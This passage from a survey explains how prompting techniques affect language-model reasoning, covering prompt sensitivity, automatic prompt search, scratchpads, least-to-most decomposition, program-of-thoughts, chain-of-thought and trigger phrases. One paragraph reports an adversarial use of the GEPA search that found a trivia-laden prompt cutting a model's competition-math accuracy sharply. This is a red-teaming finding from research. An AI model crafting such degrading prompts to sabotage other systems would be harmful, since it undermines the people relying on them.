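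Later models remained sensitive to small changes in prompts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting alone moved scores by up to 76 points on some tasks. The study changed only features such as spacing, capital letters and the characters between fields. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst. It also describes a test of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed which models ranked highest. A ranking based on one prompt per task may therefore partly reflect which models suited the wording.

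The largest of these figures are extreme cases, and most come from older models. A comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises, found that GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to format but still affected by it, and that no format was best throughout.

Some of the apparent loss of ability comes from the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five ways of asking for an answer, using four models, seven tasks and 140,000 outputs. Some models were much more sensitive to these changes than others. Much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether the scoring program could find the answer, since a model that solves a problem can still get no credit if it puts the answer in the wrong place.

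### Automatic prompt search

If small changes matter this much and nobody can predict which will help, it makes sense to have a computer try many prompts. Reynolds and McDonell proposed in 2021 that the language model itself could write prompts for particular tasks. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure called Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE. APE gives a model some inputs with their correct outputs, and the model proposes instructions that could have produced those outputs. APE then tests each instruction on further examples and keeps the best. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

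APE's basic method is to generate candidate prompts and filter them. OPRO, which Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), also gives the model earlier prompts with their scores at each round, and the model writes new ones intended to score higher. On GSM8K, OPRO's best prompts beat human-written ones by up to 8 points.

A score shows that a prompt failed but not why. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, therefore give the model a written record of what went wrong. Their method works in a loop:

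1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only a simple one, and runs it on a few training problems.
2. It collects the model's output and reasoning, the scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to run.
3. A language model reads this record, works out which parts of the prompt caused the successes and failures, and writes a new version.
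4. GEPA runs the new version on the same problems. If the score improves, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA tests it on a separate set of problems.
5. To choose the next prompt to revise, GEPA considers those that hold the best score on at least one problem, and favours those that lead on many.

The last step keeps the search from getting stuck on one good prompt. In a test on four tasks with a small open model, the average score was 61.3 with this step, compared with 54.9 when the program always revised the current best prompt.

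With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. The largest gain, from 38 to 69, was on HotpotQA, where a system must combine facts from several documents. One of the starting prompts only told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's version adds that the query should find documents the first search missed and should not rephrase the original question. Much of the gain therefore probably came from telling the model what its task was. Gains in mathematics, where the task is clearer from the start, were smaller, at 6 and 10 points.

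GEPA's prompts consist mostly of instructions, and they outperformed those of a leading rival method that also searches for good examples. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this partly to newer models being better at following instructions. Prompts that GEPA developed for the small open model also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, so the gains did not come only from quirks of the small model.

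Agrawal and colleagues used the same search to find harmful prompts by rewarding it for lowering scores. It found a prompt that mixed the normal instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition fell from 76% to 10%, although the prompt did not change the task or the required answer format. An ordinary user is unlikely to write such a prompt.

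### Roles and personas

Many users begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. This made sense to try with GPT-3, because a model that imitates all kinds of writers can imitate a poor translator as well as a good one. Reynolds and McDonell also saw characters as a compact way to ask for several qualities at once. If a user asks GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and point out mistakes, it may produce a comic dialogue in which one speaker objects to everything. A conversation between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and is more likely to stay on course. Their translation scores give only weak support for calling the model an expert. The prompt with a "masterful" translator scored 3 points higher than the colon format on the smaller model and 0.4 points lower on the larger one.

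Controlled tests on later models give little reason to expect that assigning a model an expert role will make its answers more factually accurate. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng et al., 2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found that adding a role did not improve accuracy overall. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) compared expert prompts with plain ones across fields and found both gains and losses. Results also depended on the language of the role prompt, and the best ones did not always come from English or Chinese, the languages with the most training data.

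A likely reason is that an instruction-tuned model is already trained to answer competently, so the word "expert" rules out very little, and it cannot add medical knowledge that the model lacks. A role can still be useful for specifying the audience or style. For example, asking for a diagnosis to be explained as a doctor would explain it to a worried parent gives the model information that the question alone does not contain.

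## Scratchpads: writing out the steps of a procedure

A model may be unable to do a task even when the prompt makes the task clear. GPT-3, for example, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Models of that period could write short programs that solved a problem, but they usually failed to predict what those programs would output. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attributed these failures partly to the model having to produce its answer in one forward pass.

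The researchers left the network as it was and changed the task. The model first wrote the intermediate steps in a scratchpad and then gave the answer. In most experiments they fine-tuned models on examples with the steps written out, and in a few they only put such examples in the prompt.

### Adding 29 and 57

For addition, the scratchpad follows the method taught in school, adding digits from right to left and carrying. Nye and colleagues put spaces between the digits so that each digit is a separate token, and they mark the carry with the letter C.

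| Line in the scratchpad | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0 | The model copies the problem. The carry starts at 0. |
| 2 + 5 , 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so 6 goes after the comma and the carry becomes 1. The 9 and the 7 drop out. |
| , 8 6 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so 8 goes in front of the 6. The carry is 0 again. |
| 0 8 6 | The last carry goes in front of the result. |
| 8 6 | The model gives the answer without the leading zero. |

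Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one: the digits still to be added, the digits of the result so far, and the carry. At each step, the model only has to add two digits and a carry. Without a scratchpad, it has to begin with the 8, which depends on a carry from a column it hasn't written down. In an eight-digit sum, the first digit can depend on carries from all the other columns.

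Nye and colleagues expected several benefits from scratchpads. A longer problem gets a longer scratchpad, so the amount of computation can grow with the difficulty. The model can look back at a carry it has written instead of keeping it in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Small errors in activations can grow as a calculation goes on, but a written digit has an exact value, though later lines will still build on it if it is wrong. People can also read the scratchpad, see where the model goes wrong and change the format, which Nye and colleagues found useful in practice.

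To test this, they fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to add, while models trained only on the sums failed even at the largest size. The team then tried nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training. Larger models did better on these if they had a scratchpad, but models without one failed completely.

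The scratchpad models had an advantage in training, though, because every example showed the steps of the addition as well as the sum. To test whether this explained the gap, Nye and colleagues took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did not do significantly better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit seems to come from writing out the steps while answering.

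### Polynomials and Python programs

The team next tried harder procedures. To evaluate −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, the model writes the value of each term (−7, 7 and 5) and then the total, 5. To predict the output of a Python program, it writes a trace, which lists each line of code as it runs, followed by the current values of the variables. For a short program that doubles the number 8 twice in a loop, the trace records the variable as 8, then 16, then 32, along with a counter that falls from 2 to 0.

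| Task | Method | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 4 demonstrations | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python programs | 3 demonstrations | 11% | 26.5% |
| Synthetic Python programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written Python programs | Fine-tuning on 374 problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Human-written Python programs | Fine-tuning with 17,000 more programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

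The 26.5% depends on a scoring rule that Nye and colleagues relaxed after seeing the model's outputs. In the last line of the trace, the model was supposed to assign the result to a variable called "output", but it kept using the variable's old name. Its accuracy under the original rule was about zero, so they changed the rule to accept the old name. The change is reasonable, since the model had computed the right value. The gap is just as clear for the fine-tuned models, which didn't need this change.

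The scratchpad at first did worse on human-written programs. Each of these problems has three test inputs, and the table counts a problem as solved only if the model gets all three right. Counting each input separately puts the scratchpad slightly ahead, at 24.6% to 22.0%, though both scores are poor. A trace is much longer than an answer and has many more places to go wrong, which may be why 374 problems were too few to learn from.

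To get more training data, Nye and colleagues had the model write 80 programs for each training problem and ran them in a Python interpreter, which supplied correct traces. They kept every program that ran without an error, even if it didn't solve the problem. With this data the scratchpad model solved more than three times as many problems as before, while the direct model got worse. Adding hundreds of thousands of traces from a programming site and millions of single-line examples raised the scratchpad model's score to 26.6%, but the team didn't report results for a direct model trained on the same mixture.

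All the scores for human-written programs also exclude the longest computations. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and the correct trace fit within that limit for only 212 of the 500 test problems.

### Steps in the prompt alone

EleutherAI's arithmetic test of GPT-3, which used prompts alone, also covered more deeply nested expressions. An expression's depth is the number of levels of operations it contains. In the prompts with steps, each demonstration works from the innermost brackets outwards. For example, (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 becomes (9 + −2 × 7) × 6, then (9 + −14) × 6, then −5 × 6, and finally −30.

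| Depth | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy with direct answers | Malformed outputs with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 46.25% |

Padding the direct prompts with spaces to match the length of the prompts with steps did not help. Writing out the steps helped at every depth, but deeper expressions were still difficult. At depth 3, nearly half the outputs were malformed, mostly because GPT-3 made mistakes with the brackets. EleutherAI suggested that the steps had become too complex, since the model has to copy a long expression correctly each time it simplifies one part. The addition scratchpad has less of this problem because the remaining sum gets shorter with every line.

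EleutherAI's branched task divided the work among separate calls to GPT-3. For example, the question might be to find g(3), where f(x) = 4(x − 1) + 4(x + 2) and g(x) = 5f(x + 2) + 2f(x − 1). One call works out that g(3) requires f(5) and f(2). Further calls compute f(5) = 44 and f(2) = 20, and a last call combines them into 5 × 44 + 2 × 20 = 260. Each additional function refers twice to the one before it, so the number of calls roughly doubles with each level.

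At depth 1, accuracy was 22.0% with separate calls and 2.8% with direct answers. At depth 3, it was 0.9% and 0.0%, respectively. Splitting the problem into separate calls helped, but one wrong call makes the final answer wrong. The prompt may also have lowered GPT-3's accuracy, because some of the published demonstrations contain mistakes. One replaces 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 with 35 + 38 but still gives the correct total, 76.

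In MathQA, the set of word problems on which GPT-3 did little better than guessing, a written solution might use the fact that distance equals speed times time without stating it. A model that imitates such a solution still has to make that inference in a single pass. The problems also share no procedure, so demonstrations of some don't show how to solve others.

Even for plain addition, the value of a scratchpad depends on what the model can already do. Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, gave a later version of GPT-3 three demonstrations and found that a scratchpad did not improve on ordinary question-and-answer examples. When they put commas between the digits, the ordinary examples stopped working and the scratchpad helped a lot. GPT-3 had apparently already learned some way of adding numbers in their usual format, so a digit-by-digit method did not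 help there.

They also removed parts of the scratchpad one at a time. Accuracy fell when the demonstrations no longer stated the digit to write and the digit to carry, and when they no longer marked which number in a sum such as 1 + 8 + 9 was the carry. Whether the prompt called the model "a perfect calculator" or a robot made little difference. "Let's think step by step" did not work at all for this task. The tests were small, with 100 pairs of numbers for each length, but they suggest that a scratchpad works by spelling out the procedure so that the model has little to infer.

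### Splitting a question into smaller ones

With a scratchpad, someone has to specify the steps in advance. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) instead had the model break each problem into smaller questions itself. One prompt shows the model how to split a problem into easier ones, and another shows it how to solve them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next.

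One task is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model first writes out progressively longer lists: "think", "think, machine", and the full list. It solves "think, machine" by joining k and e into "ke". For the full list, it starts from "ke", finds that "learning" ends in g, and gives "keg". Because each list adds one word to the one before, the model only has to add one letter at a time.

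The comparison prompt used chain-of-thought demonstrations, which worked out all the letters from scratch for each list. The demonstrations in both prompts used lists of only two and three words. On lists of four words, least-to-most prompting scored 94.0% and chain-of-thought prompting 84.2%. On lists of twelve words, the scores were 74.0% and 31.8%. Using eight chain-of-thought demonstrations instead of two raised the chain-of-thought score only to 38.4%. The model's errors were mostly letters dropped or repeated during joining, and it rarely picked a wrong letter.

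The difference was larger still on SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a series of actions. Least-to-most prompting translated 99.7% of the long commands correctly, compared with 16.2% for chain-of-thought prompting. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored only slightly higher overall, 62.4% compared with 60.9%, but about 6 points higher on problems that take five steps or more.

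Lists and commands are easy to split, but a word problem may have no obvious parts. Zhou and colleagues found that when a person split up the GSM8K problems the model had missed, it could solve almost all of them. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right steps, which the demonstrations did not reliably teach. A prompt for splitting mathematics problems also didn't work for questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

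### Handing the steps to a program interpreter

A model that has found the right steps can still get the arithmetic wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, had the model write its steps as a Python program and left the calculation to an interpreter. One of their GSM8K examples concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The program stores these numbers under names such as "total_eggs" and "eaten_eggs", subtracts to get "sold_eggs", and multiplies by the price. The interpreter runs the program and returns 18, so the model never has to work out that nine eggs are left.

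With Codex, a version of GPT-3 for writing code, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% with chain-of-thought prompting to 71.6%. On FinQA, a set of company finance questions with many large numbers, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. Chen and colleagues also tried keeping the chain of thought and correcting its arithmetic with a calculator, but accuracy on GSM8K reached only 65.4%. They blamed the rigid way the calculator was attached, which missed many of the errors.

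The form of the program mattered too. When the variables were named a, b and c instead of something meaningful, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Accuracy fell to 45.8% when the model had to write a single equation, even though the interpreter still did all the arithmetic. So breaking the problem into named steps helps a model set up the calculation as well as carry it out.

An interpreter doesn't check whether the program answers the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another set of financial questions. In 47% the model had given a variable the wrong value, in 33% it had used the wrong calculation, and in 15% it had made both errors. They doubted that programs would help much with commonsense questions, which require little calculation.

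### Longer problems

Long addition works for numbers of any length, so a model that has learned it properly should handle numbers far longer than those in its training examples. Nye and colleagues went only from eight digits in training to ten in testing. According to a review in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025), several later projects used scratchpads and other format changes to get transformers (the standard type of language model) to solve arithmetic problems two to three times as long as those in training, with high but not perfect accuracy.

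Other experiments have had mixed results on whether training with written steps is enough for a model to handle longer problems than it was trained on. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026), small transformers trained with written steps scored close to chance on sequences twice as long as any in their training data. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports much better results on a task that chains simple operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. Models trained with written steps on chains of three to five operations did well on longer chains, while models trained without written steps did not.

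The type of problem may account for some of this disagreement. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, trained models to judge whether statements in logic were true and tested them on statements that need longer proofs. Models that wrote out their reasoning did well on broad, shallow problems, but on narrow, deep ones they did worse than models that answered directly. The study did not test long addition, which is narrow and deep in the everyday sense because each column depends on the one before.

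Giving a model a better way to reread what it has written can help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) combined written steps with a memory tool that lets a model move a pointer through its text and read from it. It trained models on numbers of up to ten digits and tested them on numbers of up to 1,000 digits. Without the written steps or the tool, the models could handle little or nothing longer than the numbers they were trained on.

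These are mostly small models that learned one task. Large general models already know how to add, so the question is how long they can keep following a procedure. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked for the total of a given series of those words. The prompt contained all the information the models needed, and the plan was obvious. Large models that had to answer at once could not reliably add more than about six numbers. Among models that could reason first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy.

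Sinha and colleagues also had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced some of the earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers there were, the less accurately a model carried out the next step, even when the researchers scored only that step. The wrong answers may have served as bad demonstrations that the model imitated. Larger models had this problem too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not.

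*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with over a trillion parameters, on carrying out numbered lists of arithmetic operations. Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. Some of the longer problems produced very large numbers, but accuracy still fell from 59.6% to 33.6% when every value stayed below 100.

The most common first error was an arithmetic mistake. As the procedures got longer, however, models more often skipped a step or used the wrong earlier result, and these errors rose from 22.5% to 36.3% of first errors. Models also increasingly failed to give a readable answer. The study left out the leading commercial models, and its averages include some weak small ones. In a simpler test of long chains, *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning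 models had error rates below 1%, although these still rose with length.

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is the closest successor to Nye and colleagues' work on Python traces. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), it has 32 billion parameters and was trained on traces from more than 120 million functions. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that it correctly predicted the output of 85.0% of the short programs in one benchmark. Long traces could still exceed its 8,000-token limit, as they had exceeded the 512-token limit in Nye and colleagues' 2021 work.

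Rahmani also had CWM follow programs that repeatedly swap the values of five variables. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 swaps. The model usually updated the variables correctly, but it sometimes miscopied the next line of the program and then carried out the miscopied instruction. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 swaps.

If that is the main weakness, it should help to have something other than the model keep track of its place in the procedure. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write the whole solution started failing at around six disks.

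Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for every move and gave each call only the information it needed. They repeated each call until one answer led all others by a set number of votes, and threw out answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. Their system completed all the moves without an error, using a fairly small model that was not trained to reason at length. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. They also decided in advance what counted as a step, a task that Zhou and colleagues found hard for word problems.

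Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (2026) examines the case where a model is consistently wrong about a single step. The wrong answer then wins the vote at that step each time, and the whole task fails even if the model handles every other step well.

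## Chain-of-thought prompting: reasoning in ordinary language

Word problems share no fixed procedure to write out in a scratchpad, but a person can explain the solution to most of them in a few sentences. Wei and colleagues put such explanations into the prompt. Each of their demonstrations consists of a question, a chain of thought in ordinary language, and the answer. They compared this with the standard few-shot prompt, which has only the questions and answers.

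In one demonstration, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some to Denny and has 12 left. The chain of thought is that he started with 20 and ended with 12, so he gave away 20 − 12 = 8, and it ends with "The answer is 8." Wei and colleagues wrote eight such demonstrations by hand, without trying different versions to find the best. They used the same eight for four of their five sets of math problems. The fifth, AQuA, is multiple choice, so they used four solved problems from its training data instead.

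### The main experiment

The team tested five model families with greedy decoding: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on SingleOp, a set of one-step problems. The GPT-3 sizes are the team's best guess, because OpenAI had not published them for these versions.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answers only | GSM8K, chain of thought | One-step problems, answers only | One-step problems, chain of thought |
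|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | 90.9 | 88.8 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | 36.5 | 40.8 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | 41.8 | 46.6 |
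| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Codex | not published | 19.7 | 63.1 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

The best-known result is for the largest PaLM model, whose score on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. Some later papers quote slightly different figures. When the researchers used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in PaLM's equations, the score rose only to 58.6%, so most of the remaining errors were not arithmetic mistakes.

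The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a second model trained to judge its answers. PaLM beat it with eight demonstrations, but PaLM is also three times as large as GPT-3. With the demonstrations, GPT-3 solved 46.9% of the problems, which is below the record but well above the third or so that fine-tuned GPT-3 solved without the second model.

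Chain-of-thought demonstrations seem to help mainly with problems that take several steps. They did little for one-step problems. The largest models already solved over 90% of these and had little room to improve, but LaMDA with 137 billion parameters missed more than a quarter of them and still gained only 3 points. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, the demonstrations raised the same model from 7.6% to 44.9% and the largest PaLM from 42.2% to 94.7%.

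### How much model size mattered

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy only in models of around 100 billion parameters. They called it an emergent ability, meaning one that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Below 10 billion parameters, the demonstrations usually lowered accuracy, because the models imitated the style of the reasoning and wrote fluent chains that made no sense.

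The figures for GPT-3 and LaMDA fit this conclusion, but PaLM's fit it less well. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score on GSM8K, from 9.6% to 29.9%. The threshold evidently differed between families, and three to five sizes per family were too few to locate it precisely.

To find out what the larger models did better, the team read 45 wrong answers from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20, left out one step in 18, and made other errors in 7. The largest PaLM got a substantial share of each group right. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into pieces 6 inches long. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the wire to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. The team cautioned that larger models usually also get more computation in training, so size alone may not be the cause.

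The size threshold has since disappeared. In 2026, Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models of at most 35 billion parameters, and the one-third of them that benefited most gained about 69 points on GSM8K, more than the largest PaLM's entire score.

### Questions other than arithmetic

Ordinary language can describe reasoning about almost anything, and Wei and colleagues also tried the method on commonsense questions. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible. One demonstration uses a sentence about Joao Moutinho catching a screen pass in the NFC championship, followed by the reasoning that Moutinho plays soccer while the championship belongs to American football. The largest PaLM model's accuracy on this task rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. Its accuracy on questions about dates rose from 49.0% to 65.3%.

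The method did not help on every task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the largest PaLM gained less than 2 points and the largest GPT-3 lost 6. Many CommonsenseQA questions, such as where someone would go to be among people, need hardly any reasoning steps.

The team also had models join the last letters of the words in a name, a task that Zhou and colleagues later used for least-to-most prompting. On two-word names, chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM's accuracy from 7.6% to about 99%. All the demonstrations used two-word names, but the model also solved 94.8% of names with three words and 63.0% of names with four. When the demonstrations gave only answers, it solved almost none of the longer names.

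### Different writers, different demonstrations

To check whether the gain depended on one person's style, two other members of the team wrote their own chains of thought for the same eight questions. On GSM8K, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers, 14.3% with the original chains, and 15.5% and 17.6% with the two new sets. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. It also scored close to 12.6% with each of three sets of random problems from GSM8K's training data, which had solutions by people with no background in machine learning.

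Every version beat the answers-only prompt, so the method does not depend on a particular style. But the best set gained almost two and a half times as many points as the terse one, and on some tasks the differences were larger. One task was to say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one writer's demonstrations and 71.4% with another's, against about 50% with answers alone. In an early attempt to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two members of the team could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third, the team might have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

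### Reading the chains by hand

A model could reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which accuracy figures would not reveal. Wei and colleagues therefore read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA reached a correct answer on GSM8K and 50 in which it reached a wrong one.

Almost all of the chains with correct answers were sound. Two reached the right answer by coincidence according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix. In the appendix's example, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third of them go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. LaMDA worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went to eat, and then answered 12. This is the number still sunbathing, but LaMDA never subtracted the 24 that had left from the original 36.

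The team sorted the 50 chains with wrong answers by what it would take to correct them:

| Fault | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 worked out as 300 instead of 600 |
| A wrong number in an otherwise correct chain | 16% | 15 hours a week multiplied by a wage of $30 instead of by 50 weeks |
| One missing step | 22% | One recipe has 20 instructions and another has 40, but the model never adds them |
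| Larger faults | 54% | 30 more gold coins than silver, 110 in all, so the model subtracts 30 from 110 and calls the result silver |

So nearly half of the failures were close to a correct solution. In most of the rest, the model had misunderstood the question, and in 8 of the 50, some statements contradicted basic facts or didn't follow from earlier ones.

The check covers one model that solved only about one problem in seven, and the researchers judged their own method. It also provides little evidence about multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where a model can easily guess right after poor reasoning. The researchers acknowledged this limitation for all their commonsense tasks and left the analysis of those chains to future work. A sound chain also doesn't prove that the model relied on it, although the researchers found that moving the reasoning after the answer removed the benefit.

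### Trigger phrases

Demonstrations take some effort because someone has to write them for each kind of question. Reynolds and McDonell had already tried to avoid this work in 2021 by proposing phrases meant to follow any question, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

Reynolds and McDonell illustrated it with the problem of finding f(f(3)) when f(x) = x*x. GPT-3 wrote out steps, but its answer was wrong. It correctly replaced the inner f(3) with 3*3, but then turned f(3*3) into 3*3*3 and got 27. The right answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 9 × 9. On the next line GPT-3 correctly wrote that f(3) is 9, then gave 27 again. The example shows that a phrase can get a model to write out reasoning without ensuring that the reasoning is good. Reynolds and McDonell did not measure the phrase's effect on accuracy.

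They did foresee two practical difficulties. If a model gives its answer early, whatever it writes afterwards can only justify that answer. And if it writes freely, it may never state an answer, or may state one that a scoring program can't find. As a remedy, they calculated after each new token how likely GPT-3 was to continue with the words "Thus, the correct answer is", and inserted those words when the probability peaked.

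Kojima and colleagues simplified this into two fixed stages:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the opening of an answer, "Let's think step by step." The model continues from there and writes its reasoning.
2. The second prompt contains all of the first, the reasoning that the model wrote, and a phrase that calls for the answer, which for multiple choice is "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". The model runs again, and a program takes the first number or letter it writes.

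In one example, Adam buys two boxes of chocolates and five boxes of caramels, with each box holding four pieces. In the first stage, the model multiplied 4 by 2 and by 5, added the results, 8 and 20, and began a sentence about the 28 pieces. The text stops mid-sentence, probably because of the 128-token limit, but the second stage still produced the correct answer, 28.

With the instruction-tuned GPT-3, the phrase raised accuracy on MultiArith from 17.7% to 78.7% and on GSM8K by 30 points. With the largest PaLM, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Like demonstrations, the phrase did not work on small models and made little difference on one-step problems.

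Some of the other gains are smaller than they look. On the coin task, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 91.4%, but guessing yes or no would be right about half the time, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer when it scored 12.8%. When Kojima and colleagues replaced "The answer (Yes or No) is" with "The answer is", the score without the phrase rose to 53.8%. The phrase still helped a lot, raising the score to 87.8%. On StrategyQA, another set of yes-or-no questions, the same change eliminated the gain. The phrase raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with the original wording, but with the simpler wording the model scored 54.3% without the phrase and 52.3% with it. The MultiArith result hardly changed.

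### Which phrases worked

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith with the same GPT-3 model. Without any phrase, the model scored 17.7%.

| Phrase | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 78.7% |
| "First," | Encourages reasoning | 77.3% |
| "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." | Encourages reasoning | 72.2% |
| "Let's think like a detective step by step." | Encourages reasoning | 70.3% |
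| "Let's think" | Encourages reasoning | 57.5% |
| "The answer is after the proof." | Encourages reasoning | 45.7% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | Misleading | 18.8% |
| "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer." | Misleading | 18.7% |
| "By using the fact that the earth is round," | Misleading | 9.3% |
| "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." | Irrelevant | 17.5% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | Irrelevant | 15.5% |

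Reynolds and McDonell's phrase turned out to work well, despite the unlucky illustration. The single word "First," did almost as well as the best phrase, presumably because text that begins this way nearly always continues with a series of steps.

All 16 phrases went through the same two stages, so the model could always write before answering. That opportunity alone was not enough, since the irrelevant phrases left accuracy unchanged or lower. The low score for the phrase that asks for an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well and then given a wrong answer as instructed.

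The phrase also did better than poorly matched demonstrations. With chains of thought about everyday knowledge as demonstrations, the model scored 27.0% on MultiArith, compared with 88.2% with demonstrations about arithmetic. The mismatch mattered less on AQuA, where the everyday demonstrations scored 31.9% and suitable ones 39.0%. AQuA is multiple choice, like the everyday questions, so the demonstrations still showed the right form of answer.

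Reasoning that starts from a phrase has its own weaknesses. Kojima and colleagues saw the model reach the right answer, continue with unnecessary steps and end up with a wrong one. Sometimes it only reworded the question. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it sometimes chose more than one option. For example, when asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it listed exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three answers.

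### Self-consistency: voting over several chains

With greedy decoding, the model writes one chain for each question, and one bad step can make the answer wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the single chain with a vote. They kept Wei and colleagues' demonstrations but sampled 40 chains at a temperature above zero, so that the chains differed. They then ignored the reasoning and returned the most common final answer.

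The method rests on the fact that many chains can lead to the same answer. The total probability that the model gives an answer is a sum over all of them:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain), summed over all possible chains.

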